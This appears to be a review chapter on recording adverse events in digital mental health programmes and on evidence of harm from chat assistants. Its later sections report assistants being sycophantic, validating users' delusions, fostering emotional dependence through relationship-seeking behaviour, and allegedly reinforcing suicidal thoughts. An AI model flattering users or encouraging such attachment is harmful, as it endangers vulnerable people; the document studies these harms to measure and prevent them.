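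Excluding people from trials can hide serious harm even when the excluded groups are small. Imagine a product with a million users, 5% of whom would have been turned away from its trials. If the product caused serious events in 2% of that group and in nobody else, it would cause 1,000 events. A trial that excluded everyone in that group would find no excess, however many people it enrolled.

Screening users of the released product in the same way would narrow the gap, but some of the people turned away may have no other help. Chat assistants have been linked with deaths and crises, and most do not screen users this way.

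Researchers can include people at high risk if they plan for it. In the skills training group of Simon's trial, about 11% had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and about 10% had been in hospital for their mental health in the previous year. The relative effect of offering the training did not differ clearly between people with and without bipolar disorder (ratio of hazard ratios 1.07, 0.67–1.70). The interval is wide, but the result is direct evidence about people whom most trials do not enrol.

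## Asking users about harm and recording adverse events

Simon's team could count self-harm because hospitals and insurers had already recorded it. Most unwanted effects of a programme don't appear in such records. Only the user knows that an exercise brought back a bad memory, or that falling behind on the modules felt like another failure, so someone has to ask users about these effects.

### Three questionnaires and an open question

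The Negative Effects Questionnaire (NEQ) is a list of statements such as "I felt more worried". People say whether each thing happened to them during treatment, rate from 0 to 4 how badly it affected them, and say whether the treatment or something else probably caused it. Rozental, Kottorp and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Effects of Psychological Treatments*, started with 60 statements drawn from patients' accounts, the research literature and the 2014 consensus statement. They gave these to 653 people, of whom 189 had used a smartphone self-help course for social anxiety. The other 464 had been in therapy within the past two years and responded to a newspaper article or radio programme about its negative effects.

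The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups statements that the same people tend to agree with. They kept 32 statements in six groups: symptoms, quality of treatment, dependency, stigma, hopelessness and failure. A shorter version has 20 statements. The protocol of a trial that uses it, *Schema therapy versus treatment as usual for outpatients with difficult-to-treat depression*, lists the same groups except failure and describes its measurement properties as good.

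Factor analysis tends to keep questionnaire items about harms that occur together. The researchers dropped four statements about online treatment, including one about the user interface, because the answers correlated only weakly with the rest. This makes the questionnaire tidier, but those four harms may matter a good deal in an online programme even if they occur on their own. Five of the remaining 32 statements mention a therapist, so they are no use in an unguided programme.

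The Inventory for the Assessment of Negative Effects of Psychotherapy (INEP) has 21 items and covers more of a person's life, including work, family and trouble getting insurance. Its developers tested a longer draft on 195 people who had been in treatment. Rozental and colleagues, who have a competing questionnaire, object that the INEP mixes two kinds of answer scale, so it gives no clear total score, and that some items concern misconduct, such as a physical attack by the therapist, rather than the effects of properly delivered treatment. Neither objection matters much to a deployer, who should read the answers item by item and also needs to know about harm from bad delivery. When researchers use the INEP with an online programme, users answer about the programme instead of a therapist.

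The Positive and Negative Effects of Psychotherapy Scale for Internet-Based Interventions (PANEPS-I) has 27 statements, six about good effects and 21 about bad ones, and users rate how far they agree with each. Baumeister and colleagues, who used it in the Novego trial, note that the answers show only whether an effect occurred, not how harmful it was. They give reliability figures for most of their other scales but not for this one.

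| | NEQ (32 items) | INEP | PANEPS-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse or new symptoms | Ten items, including sleep, anxiety and unpleasant memories | Some items, including anxiety and worry | Two items on having got worse |
| Suicidal thoughts | One item | Included | None |
| Dependence | Two items | Included | None |
| Hopelessness, failure or self-blame | Seven items | Changes in oneself | One item, on blame |
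| Shame and stigma | Two items | Included | Four items |
| Family and friends | None | Included | Two items |
| Time pressure, technical faults, privacy | None | None | Three items |
| How bad it was | Rated from 0 to 4 | Degree of change or agreement | Not rated |
| What caused it | Treatment or other circumstances | Treatment or other circumstances | No separate question |

The PANEPS-I is unsafe as the only instrument for depressed users because it has no item on suicidal thoughts. The NEQ is the better general choice if the deployer replaces the items about therapists and adds a few about technical faults, privacy and time pressure.

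The simplest method is to ask a single open question, such as whether anything about the programme had a bad effect. Users report fewer problems this way than when given a list, because they have to remember an experience and decide for themselves that it is worth mentioning. Baumeister and colleagues cite studies in which 8% to 14% of users described side effects in their own words. In the Novego trial, 22% agreed with at least one statement on the PANEPS-I's side-effects subscale.

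But an open question can reveal harms that nobody thought to list. *How have contemporary studies evaluating self-help digital mental health interventions* (Munir, Dallison and colleagues, 2026) describes Whitu, a wellbeing app for young people that asked users to name three people who supported them. One user could not, and felt worse. None of the three questionnaires has an item for this harm. The NEQ ends with an open question to catch such harms, and any shorter version a deployer makes should keep it.

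### What Novego users reported

Baumeister and colleagues gave Novego users the PANEPS-I after twelve weeks. On the "malpractice" subscale, 66 of 97 respondents agreed with at least one item, as did 29 of 97 on the "unethical procedure" subscale. The subscale names sound worse than most of the complaints. The most common were that the programme took too much time or put too much performance pressure on them (46 of 94, or 49%) and that it did not address their personal problems enough (35 of 84, or 42%). About a quarter felt pressured to do things they did not really want to do.

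Some of the rarer answers are more worrying. Seven of 87 people said they had learned behaviours that were very harmful to them, such as saying no too often. Three of 93 said the programme had damaged their relationships with family or friends, and two of 86 felt it had changed them for the worse.

These figures come only from people who completed the final survey. Of the 153 people with access to Novego, 53 did not answer the side-effect items. If none of the 53 had a side effect, the rate for the whole group would be 14%, and if all of them did, it would be 49%. The figure for time pressure is probably too low, because people who complained of it were about eight years younger on average than those who did not, and younger participants were more likely to skip the final survey.

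People on the waiting list were not asked any of these questions, and the trial did not assess deterioration, so it can't show whether the people who complained were also the ones whose depression got worse. Baumeister and colleagues did find that the number of complaints was unrelated to how much depression improved. But this is weak evidence that the complaints were harmless, because a complaint about a slow website counted the same as one about a damaged marriage.

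The rates also depend heavily on the programme. In an earlier study that used the PANEPS-I, 21% of users of a self-help programme for habits such as skin picking complained of time or performance pressure, and 14% worried about data privacy. For Novego, the figures were 49% and 5%. Even without a control group, complaints like these show a deployer which parts of a product to change.

### When to ask

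Many studies ask about negative effects only once, at the end, when the people most likely to have had them may have dropped out. Molander, Berman and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing and Evaluating the Effectiveness of Online Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, studied a guided programme for gambling problems in routine Swedish care. Patients were given the Negative Effects Questionnaire in the last of nine or ten modules, but on average they began about four. Of 218 patients, 30 answered it, and 20 of those reported at least one negative effect. The true rate could be from 9% to 95%, depending on how many of the other 188 had negative effects. Molander and colleagues recommend asking earlier.

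Asking users at set times after sign-up, rather than at set points in the programme, would also help. A questionnaire in module nine misses everyone who stopped earlier, but an email two weeks after sign-up can still reach them. A reasonable schedule is an open question and a few items after two weeks, then the full list at the planned end and again about three months later. Anyone who cancels should get the open question immediately.

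Asking users more than once shows which effects last. The 2023 review *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* summarises a study by Görges and colleagues of an online positive psychology course, in which 8.1% of users felt dependent on the course when it ended and none did at follow-up. Earlier questions also rely less on memory, since someone looking back over twelve weeks may misremember how a bad evening in week two felt.

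### Turning answers into records

Complaints are useful as safety data only if someone records them the same way every time, so the team needs a written definition of an adverse event before the first user arrives. Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, describe one way to list possible adverse events, which other researchers have called a "dark logic" model. The team writes down how each part of the programme is supposed to help, and then how it could hurt someone. Had Whitu's makers done this, they might have foreseen that a request for three supportive people would upset a user who has none.

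The team then has to ask every user about harm, because people mostly don't report it unless asked. Researchers asked participants about adverse events in 13 of the 23 studies in the 2023 review, which calls this active collection. In two others, they recorded only what participants volunteered. The remaining eight studies collected no safety data.

Each event then needs several separate judgements. Severity is how intense it was, whereas seriousness depends on outcomes such as death or hospital admission. Relatedness is whether the programme caused it, and expectedness is whether it was on the list drawn up in advance. Here are four invented events:

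| Event | Severity | Serious? | Caused by the programme? | Expected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two anxious days after an exposure exercise | Moderate | No | Probably | Yes |
| Hospital admission with a broken leg | Severe | Yes | No | No |
| Distress after the website repeatedly refuses a password | Mild | No | Yes | Yes |
| Suicide attempt in week four by someone with an earlier attempt | Severe | Yes | Impossible to say | Yes |

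Users' own ratings of an effect cannot replace a judgement of how serious it is. In the NEQ study, 97 people reported thoughts that it would be better not to exist and that they should take their own life. On average, they rated the impact of this at 1.11 out of 4, the lowest of all 32 items. A system that passed on only effects with high impact ratings would have missed many of these people, so a person needs to respond promptly to any "yes" to such an item, whatever the rating.

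Many experts think the standard definition of "serious" is too narrow for mental health products. Taher, Bhanushali and colleagues (*Bridging the gap from medical to psychological safety assessment*, 2024) put 64 statements to a panel of 20 researchers, clinicians and industry specialists. Eighteen completed the final round, and 80% agreement counted as consensus. All 18 agreed that an increase in self-harm or in harm to others should count as serious even if nobody goes to hospital, and 17 said the same of suicide attempts. Sixteen would include any harm that lasts longer than six months.

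These additions are sensible, but a deployer that changed the definition could no longer compare its counts with anyone else's. It is better to keep the standard category and report the additional events separately.

The last step is to report both the number of people with adverse events and the number of events, separately for users and a comparison group. In Bragesjö and colleagues' trial of an online treatment for recent trauma, 16 of 51 treated people reported 63 events, while 11 of 51 on the waiting list reported 35. The treated group reported almost twice as many events, but the difference in the number of people reporting them is small enough to be due to chance (odds ratio 1.66, 0.68–4.05).

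Comparison groups often get no questions about harm. *Effectiveness of a transdiagnostic individually tailored Internet-based and mobile-supported intervention*, a trial protocol for Dutch students, plans to give the INEP only to people who receive the programme. Some items apply only to them, but both groups can report headaches, bad nights or arguments at home. Carl and colleagues asked both groups about unwanted symptoms in a trial of Daylight, an app for anxiety. Users reported significantly fewer symptoms, such as fatigue, headaches and low mood, than people without the app. If the researchers had asked only users, the symptoms they reported would have looked like possible side effects.

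### Judging what caused an event

When reviewers judge whether a drug caused an adverse event, they usually know how the drug acts on the body and when the person took it. For a digital programme, Gómez Bergin and colleagues suggest checking whether the event followed use, whether the person had ever had the same symptom before, and what the person thinks caused it. Each is worth recording, but none is enough to establish the cause when the illness comes and goes.

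When people use a programme regularly, the timing of an adverse event is weak evidence that the programme caused it. If someone completes a module every week, any adverse event will occur within seven days of one. People who have had the same symptom before may be the easiest to make ill again, so an earlier episode does not rule out the programme as the cause. Improvement after someone stops using the programme is also weak evidence, because people tend to stop when their symptoms are worst and would often have improved anyway.

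Users' opinions about what caused a negative effect can be hard to interpret. In the gambling study, patients attributed an average of 72% of their negative effects to the programme and the rest to other circumstances. The one person who found the treatment unmotivating blamed other circumstances, even though the complaint was about the treatment itself. Two people had suicidal thoughts and both attributed them to something other than the programme, which may well be right but can't be confirmed from their answers.

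It helps to offer more than two possible causes. *Side effects of the metacognitive training for depression* used a modified NEQ that let people choose between the programme in the study, other therapies and other circumstances. This would have been useful in the Novego trial, where many participants were already seeing a therapist.

Some events result from the study rather than the product. In a trial of SlowMo, a digital therapy for paranoia, reviewers rated only one serious event as definitely related to taking part. A participant in the control group, who had never used SlowMo, complained after researchers passed information to the participant's clinical team.

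Even careful reviewers can miss a harm if they judge one case at a time. Suppose that 10 in every 100 people with bipolar disorder relapse within three months without an app, 12 in every 100 relapse with it, and the app prevents no relapses. The app then caused two of the 12 relapses among users, so the chance that it caused any given one is one in six. A reviewer would reasonably classify all 12 as "probably unrelated" and would be right about ten. But if the final report lists only related events, it will leave out all 12, including the two the app caused.

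*Adverse Events of Mood Monitoring and Ambulatory Assessment* (Astill Wright, Monk-Cunliffe and colleagues, 2025) left relapses out of its pooled analysis because rates of 40% to 60% seemed too high to be the result of mood monitoring. Mood monitoring surely didn't cause most of those relapses. But if it raised the rate from 50% to 55%, that would be a large harm, and nobody could detect it from individual cases.

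Relatedness ratings are therefore best used to find faults that can be fixed, such as an exercise that several people say made them panic. To find out whether a product causes harm overall, analysts should compare all events between groups, including those reviewers called unrelated. Simon's trial analysed suicide attempts this way. If a committee rates relatedness, its members should not know which group each person was in.

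### Whether short-term distress counts

Some treatments are meant to cause temporary discomfort, so researchers disagree about whether to count it as an adverse event. In the study by Taher and colleagues, 16 of the 18 experts agreed that short-term distress from facing painful experiences is "a part of the therapy process and should not be considered an adverse event". Fifteen also agreed that it could lead to harm and someone should monitor it.

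There are good arguments for the panel's view. Flagging every anxious evening after an exposure exercise would make the important reports hard to find. Describing normal discomfort as harm could also scare people away from a treatment that works.

Nobody can tell when distress first appears whether it will be short-term. Enander and colleagues tested a guided online treatment for body dysmorphic disorder, in which people are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Early in the trial, 15 of the 47 people given the treatment reported mild adverse events, mainly anxiety and feeling generally worse, compared with 6 of the 47 given supportive therapy. After three months the events had subsided for everyone except four people, all in the treatment group. Two of the four still slept badly because of anxiety that they attributed to the exposure exercises. If the researchers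 had treated early distress as part of the therapy and not recorded it, they would have had no record of how these four people's problems began.

The panel was also not well placed to settle the matter. It included no patients. The researchers offered panel members authorship, and the author list includes people from Big Health and SilverCloud, which sell such programmes. The experts may still be right, but these companies have an interest in not counting distress as an adverse event.

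For the 2025 study *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions*, researchers from the same group interviewed 15 people who had used digital programmes, mostly without human support. Several accepted that feeling worse could be normal and wanted the programme to include this information. Only one of the 15 had received any information about possible side effects, and users who haven't been warned can be shocked by distress that a therapist would expect.

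Some of the distress came from feeling that the programme was pointless or wasn't helping, rather than from facing painful experiences. One woman burst into tears in the second week of a programme for an eating disorder because it "felt so pointless". Another, who used a programme for postnatal depression for two years, said that its failure to help made her low moments worse and left her wondering what was wrong with her. The researchers concluded that non-response can lead to frustration, isolation and self-blame. This distress isn't a step towards recovery, but it could produce the same scores on a weekly mood scale as the discomfort of a successful exposure exercise.

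One interviewee suggested that an app could detect low mood after a session and reply that this could be normal. The message would comfort most people, but it would also encourage the few who were really getting worse to carry on. It would be safer for the app to tell users that a dip is common and give a date by which it should have passed, then check again on that date.

The disagreement is fairly easy to resolve for record-keeping. Distress after an exercise is unwanted, so it counts as an adverse event. The team can record it as mild and expected, note when it ends, and leave it out of the urgent alerts. If it lasts beyond the time set in advance, or the person stops using the programme because of it, the team changes the classification. This takes one line in a database and lets analysts check later how much of the "normal" distress was temporary.

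### What trials actually record

Few studies come close to this standard. Munir and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of self-help programmes for young people published since 2019. Twelve described how they assessed adverse events, and Linardon and colleagues found that about the same share of app trials reported them. Eight of the 37 studies reported what they found. Only four did both, and 21 did neither. Some teams may have monitored their participants without reporting it, but readers cannot assume that they did.

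Three of the 37 studies implied that no adverse events had occurred without explaining how researchers had checked for them. In one, the evidence was a statement that nobody had reported adverse effects from mindfulness programmes. Two studies relied on distressed young people to contact the research team, and researchers asked parents in only two studies.

The pattern is similar for adults. Gómez Bergin and colleagues examined 23 registered trials with both a protocol and results available. Sixteen mentioned adverse events somewhere, but only six reported any in their main results. Six trials addressed whether events were serious, and two addressed whether they were expected. Two stated that adverse events were not applicable. Six of the 12 trials of programmes with remote support or none mentioned adverse events, compared with 9 of the 11 trials with direct or brief human support.

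A study can also report no adverse events when its own data show that symptoms got worse. The 2023 review found seven studies that reported none. In one, some participants' symptoms had worsened. In another, a trial of the insomnia programme Sleepio with 3,755 students, treatment led to a sustained increase in symptoms of mania. The researchers had measured these changes but did not classify them as adverse events.

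Reasons for dropping out are another neglected source of evidence about harm. Gómez Bergin and colleagues found trials that reported no adverse events but listed reasons for leaving that would have counted as adverse events, sometimes serious ones, under other trials' definitions. Anyone judging whether a product's safety record is believable can start by reading the reasons users gave for leaving, which takes little effort.

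In a small trial of EMPOWER, a relapse-prevention app for people with schizophrenia, peer support workers telephoned users every two weeks to ask how they were. Among the 42 people assigned to the app, 11 had a total of 13 adverse events that the researchers linked to it. One was serious, a brief hospital admission for a physical complaint that the person partly attributed to feeling overwhelmed by installing the app. EMPOWER may be no more harmful than apps with no recorded adverse events, since most of those apps had nobody telephoning users. A deployer that starts asking users properly about harm should therefore expect to record more adverse events, and outsiders should not penalise it for the increase.

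### Whether frequent symptom questions do harm

Four of the events in the EMPOWER trial were episodes of unhelpful rumination that users blamed on the app's daily questions. One of these users, who usually coped by "burying things", left the study. Any monitoring system that asks people how they feel could make some of them feel worse, perhaps by reminding them that they are ill or showing them a decline that they feel unable to stop.

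The main evidence is the 2025 review by Astill Wright and colleagues, which covered 77 studies of people with depression or bipolar disorder who rated their symptoms at least weekly for three months or more. Only 15 reported adverse events. Mood worsened in about 2% (1%–2%) of participants, and about 4% (2%–7%) found the monitoring too burdensome or stressful.

The 2% comes from four studies without randomised control groups, so some of these people's moods would have fallen anyway. The figure could also be too low, because the studies that reported adverse events took them from the reasons people gave for leaving, which misses anyone who felt worse but stayed. Three randomised trials compared the burden with and without mood monitoring and gave a pooled odds ratio of 3.38, but the interval runs from 0.61 to 18.80, so monitoring could be a considerable burden or none at all.

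On this evidence, frequent questions probably upset a small minority of users, and nobody knows whether they cause lasting harm. Deployers should keep asking, because otherwise they would not know which users were getting worse. But they should let users skip questions, ask whether the questions themselves are upsetting, and count any reported upset as an adverse event like any other.

Machleid, Michnevich and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Measurement-Based Care Interventions for Mental Health*, reviewed 103 studies in which people with diagnosed mental disorders tracked their symptoms remotely. On average, people answered about three quarters of the prompts. They answered a smaller share when they got more prompts a day, but not when each prompt contained more questions. This finding comes from comparing different studies, and it concerns response rates rather than distress. Still, a deployer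 that wants to ask less of its users should probably reduce the number of prompts before it shortens the questionnaire.

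## What is known about harm from chat assistants

Nobody has pooled trials of chat assistants to estimate a deterioration rate, as Karyotaki and colleagues did for unguided iCBT. The best evidence on symptoms comes from a few small trials of assistants built for mental health. Larger studies have measured loneliness and dependence in users of general-purpose assistants. Reports from people who believe an assistant harmed them or someone close to them, and OpenAI's counts of distressed users, can reveal kinds of harm but not how often an assistant causes it.

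### Trials of assistants built for mental health

Older mental health chatbots picked their replies from text that people had written in advance, whereas a generative assistant composes them with a large language model. Three randomised trials of generative assistants give some information about safety:

| | Therabot | Woebot, generative version | ChatMind and ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder | Adults with no current suicide plan and no attempt in the past year | Adults not in psychiatric treatment |
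| People given a generative assistant | 106 | 81 | 44 (ChatMind) and 60 (ChatGPT) |
| Comparison group | 104 without access | 79 with a scripted version | 43 with no assistant |
| Length | 8 weeks | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Safety results | 15 staff interventions for safety, 13 corrected replies | No serious or product-related adverse events | No adverse events reported |

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) tested Therabot, an app from Dartmouth College, in people recruited through social media advertisements. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in users with generalised anxiety disorder, but gives no figures for the control group. In the depression trials that Karyotaki and colleagues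 pooled, average PHQ-9 scores fell by 30% in people who had no programme, so some of the 51% fall would probably have happened without Therabot. The announcement also reports that "all participants" using Therabot had a marked reduction in symptoms. This more likely refers to the averages of the three diagnostic groups than to every individual, so it does not establish that nobody deteriorated.

The 28 staff interventions amount to about one for every four users. At that rate, a product with 100,000 similar users would need roughly 26,000 interventions over the same period. The trial tested Therabot together with staff who checked conversations and could step in, so the results may not apply to the app alone. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, says "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

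The Woebot trial compared two versions of the same product, so it cannot show how users would have fared without either. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who worked for Woebot's maker, studied satisfaction, users' bond with the app and safety, but not changes in symptoms. They also tightly restricted the generative version, using software to check everything users typed and to keep any message that seemed to express a risk of harm from reaching the language model.

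After the trial, staff read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke their rules against diagnoses, medical advice, offensive language and off-topic answers. By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 700 replies. When one user said only that they felt hungover, a reply that passed every check suggested that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". This would be a bad answer for someone trying to stop drinking, but none of the rules covered it.

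*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* reports the third trial, in which Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) asked people to use either ChatMind, a therapy app, or ordinary ChatGPT three times a week. Compared with no assistant, ChatMind lowered depression scores (PHQ-9) by 0.47 standard deviations and ChatGPT by 0.44. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety or well-being. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, and dropout was also higher with ChatMind. Kuta and colleagues state that nobody reported an adverse event, but the measures they list include no questions about adverse events.

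The spread of PHQ-9 scores was also uneven, and the analysis was adjusted for this. The unevenness may have a harmless explanation, but Bergin's deterioration effect, in which some people get much better and others much worse, would also produce it. Individual change scores for each group would help distinguish between these explanations.

The main results of these three trials are averages, satisfaction scores and event counts, not deterioration rates. Together, the trials gave a generative assistant to 291 people. If these people deteriorated at the 5.8% rate of unguided programmes, about 17 would get worse, too few for a useful comparison with controls. Even if none of the 291 had a serious adverse event, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

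A longer study, *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), followed 299 users of an assistant from the company Slingshot AI for up to a year. Depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations at ten weeks, but there was no control group and everyone had at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety at the start, so natural recovery and regression to the mean could explain much of this. The researchers sorted users by the course of their symptoms into non-responding (57.2%), improving (37.1%) and rapidly improving (5.7%) groups. Some users may still have got worse, because this type of analysis looks for a few typical courses and can place a small number of people who deteriorated among the non-responders.

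*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations (0.17–0.62). The effect on anxiety was close to zero across eight studies. Kuta and colleagues caution that earlier pooled analyses mixed generative assistants with scripted ones, which are easier to make safe.

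### Loneliness and dependence over several weeks

The best-known study of a general-purpose assistant is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the study lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it.

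But the researchers did not assign the amount of use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who became lonelier in week two for other reasons might then have talked to ChatGPT more. Participants averaged just over five minutes of use a day, and nobody averaged more than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to an assistant for hours.

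Loneliness fell slightly on average in the trial by Fang and colleagues, but every group used an assistant, so the trial cannot show whether the assistant caused the fall. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of an AI tool for students, loneliness also fell over the semester in the control group, though it fell faster among users.

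Voice and topic, which the researchers did assign, had small effects. In the 2025 report, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, but the advantage shrank with heavier use. However, *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) summarises the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. This evidence doesn't justify choosing voice over text for safety reasons. The trial could also have missed dependence that formed quickly, because it first measured dependence at the end of week one, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

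In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed whom these participants wanted to confide in. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. In two further experiments, people chose a human or an AI to talk to about an emotional experience, and the researchers then assigned them one at random. After five minutes with an AI, people became more willing to choose one next time, even if they had originally wanted a human. This could help someone who has nobody to talk to, but it could also harm someone who stops calling a friend. The study measured preferences, so it can't show which happens more often.

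An assistant's manner may also affect how attached users become. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 people that varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but their signs of attachment and their intention to seek AI companionship grew. Their psychosocial health showed no discernible benefit. Monitoring that relies only on satisfaction ratings could therefore miss growing dependence.

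The strongest evidence on loneliness comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and blocked access to more than thirty assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and people in that group met others in person more often. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

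An effect of this size is hard to notice in one person but could matter across a large population. Suppose 10% of users score above a threshold for severe loneliness. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score falls by 0.10 standard deviations, about 8.4% will remain above the threshold, which is 16 fewer per thousand users.

Most of Zhao's participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of conversation topics. Some people in the two-week group said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked an assistant. If this explains the result, the harm consists of missed conversations with other people, which a deployer could not detect even by reading every chat.

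These results call for some caution because participants knew which group they were in, and all of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, but by then only 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group were responding. The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people usually spent with AI each day, which is some evidence against a causal reading of the association between heavy use and loneliness in Fang's trial.

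Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents. Anxiety and depression at the first measurement predicted later dependence on an assistant, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This suggests that heavy use is associated with poor mental health at least partly because people who are already struggling turn to assistants. Heavy use would then be a reasonable sign that someone may need help, even if it did not cause the problem.

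### What OpenAI's counts measure

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health emergency in a given week. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026), in *An Echo Chamber of One*, convert the percentages into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users:

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
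| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI also identified users with signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Nobody outside the company has verified any of these figures. They come from software that classifies conversations, and even a low error rate can distort the count when a sign is rare. If the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users, it would produce 400,000 false cases, equal to most of the total for psychosis and mania. The software would also miss anyone in danger who did not write about it.

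Even a perfect count would measure distress among users, not harm from the product. People may open ChatGPT because they already have suicidal thoughts. Suppose that 1,500 of a product's million users express such thoughts in a week. All 1,500 may have had them beforehand, and some may have felt better after the conversation. Alternatively, the assistant may have made 300 of them worse. The published figure would be 0.15% in both cases. The count could also rise because the product improved and people in trouble began to trust it more.

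*It is the journey not the destination* (2026) points out that similar words can reflect very different states of mind, and that what people say in a conversation is not a simple guide to harm in real life. It recommends asking users to donate their transcripts and, with consent, linking these to health records. This would show what happened to people after the conversation, which the current counts do not.

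Weekly figures are also hard to convert into yearly ones. The number of users who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a year could be anywhere from about 1.2 million, if the same people appear every week, to about 62 million, if different people appear each week. Deployers could resolve this by reporting how many separate users they identify in a year and how many appear repeatedly.

Deaths among users raise the same problem. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* notes that with so many users, nobody should be surprised that some die by suicide. If 10 in every 100,000 users would die by suicide each year without the product, that would be 80,000 deaths among 800 million users. An assistant that raised the risk by 1% would cause another 800, and nobody could detect the increase from individual cases. Known deaths therefore cannot show whether an assistant raises the suicide rate, even if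 there are only a few.

### Accounts from users, families and courts

The largest set of personal accounts discussed here comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by AI. The group collected reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from people who said they had been harmed and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

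Clinicians judged that 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%) described delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious (47 of the 102). In 50 of the 102, the writer described the assistant as validating the beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 56.8% mentioned social isolation, 33.0% the breakdown of a relationship and 16.8% the loss of a job. Four of the reports from relatives or others described a death by suicide.

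These percentages cannot be applied to users in general, because people came to the website to report harm. The researchers had no transcripts or medical records to check the reports against. The form for relatives asked directly whether the person had isolated themselves and whether they had said the AI was conscious, which may have made relatives more likely to report both. Paired raters often disagreed about whether a short account described a delusion. Only eight reports mentioned recovery, but people in other reports may also have recovered.

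The accounts are more useful for showing what to look for. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so asking only about previous illness would miss many similar cases. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, much longer than any of the three trials of mental health assistants. Even if those trials were safe for their participants, they could have ended before this kind of problem began.

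Only 86 reports gave a date for when the problems began, and many of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with users and flatter them. It also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations that month. These changes may have contributed, but people filling in a form from August onwards were likely to report recent events anyway, and the number of users was growing. The pattern is worth investigating, which would require records of which model version each person had used. Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other mental health research, and the head of the Human Line Project is also an author.

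Au Yeung and colleagues describe how an assistant might strengthen a delusion. Language models learn partly from people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. If a user suggests an unusual belief and the assistant agrees, the user may express it more confidently in the next message, which can prompt stronger agreement. This is plausible, but intensive use could also be an early symptom of psychosis rather than a cause, because someone becoming psychotic may sleep less and spend more of the night talking to an assistant. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that the label "AI psychosis" implies a cause that nobody has established.

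Several lawsuits allege that chat assistants reinforced suicidal thoughts in people who later died. Diel and colleagues treat these as allegations that no court has ruled on, and stress that individual cases are not representative and do not prove causation. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, reviews news coverage, but journalists select unusual cases, and most deaths never become news.

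A single case can still be important if the conversation is available, because it may show that an assistant encouraged someone to harm themselves or discouraged them from getting help. Deployers should correct such a fault whether or not it changed what the person did, so they should investigate serious complaints without waiting for a court to decide who was responsible.

### How strong the evidence is for each kind of harm

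The review by Diel and colleagues covers 119 articles about harm from generative assistants, published by August 2026. They sorted each article into one category and described the type of evidence:

| Subject | Articles | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary | Data of any kind |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with invented cases or standard questions | Whether bad replies harm real users |
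| Weaker thinking or learning | 15 | Experiments, correlations and interviews | Long-term effects |
| Dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies with a single measurement | Cause and effect, and validated questionnaires |
| Psychosis | 7 | 6 theoretical articles | Data from patients |

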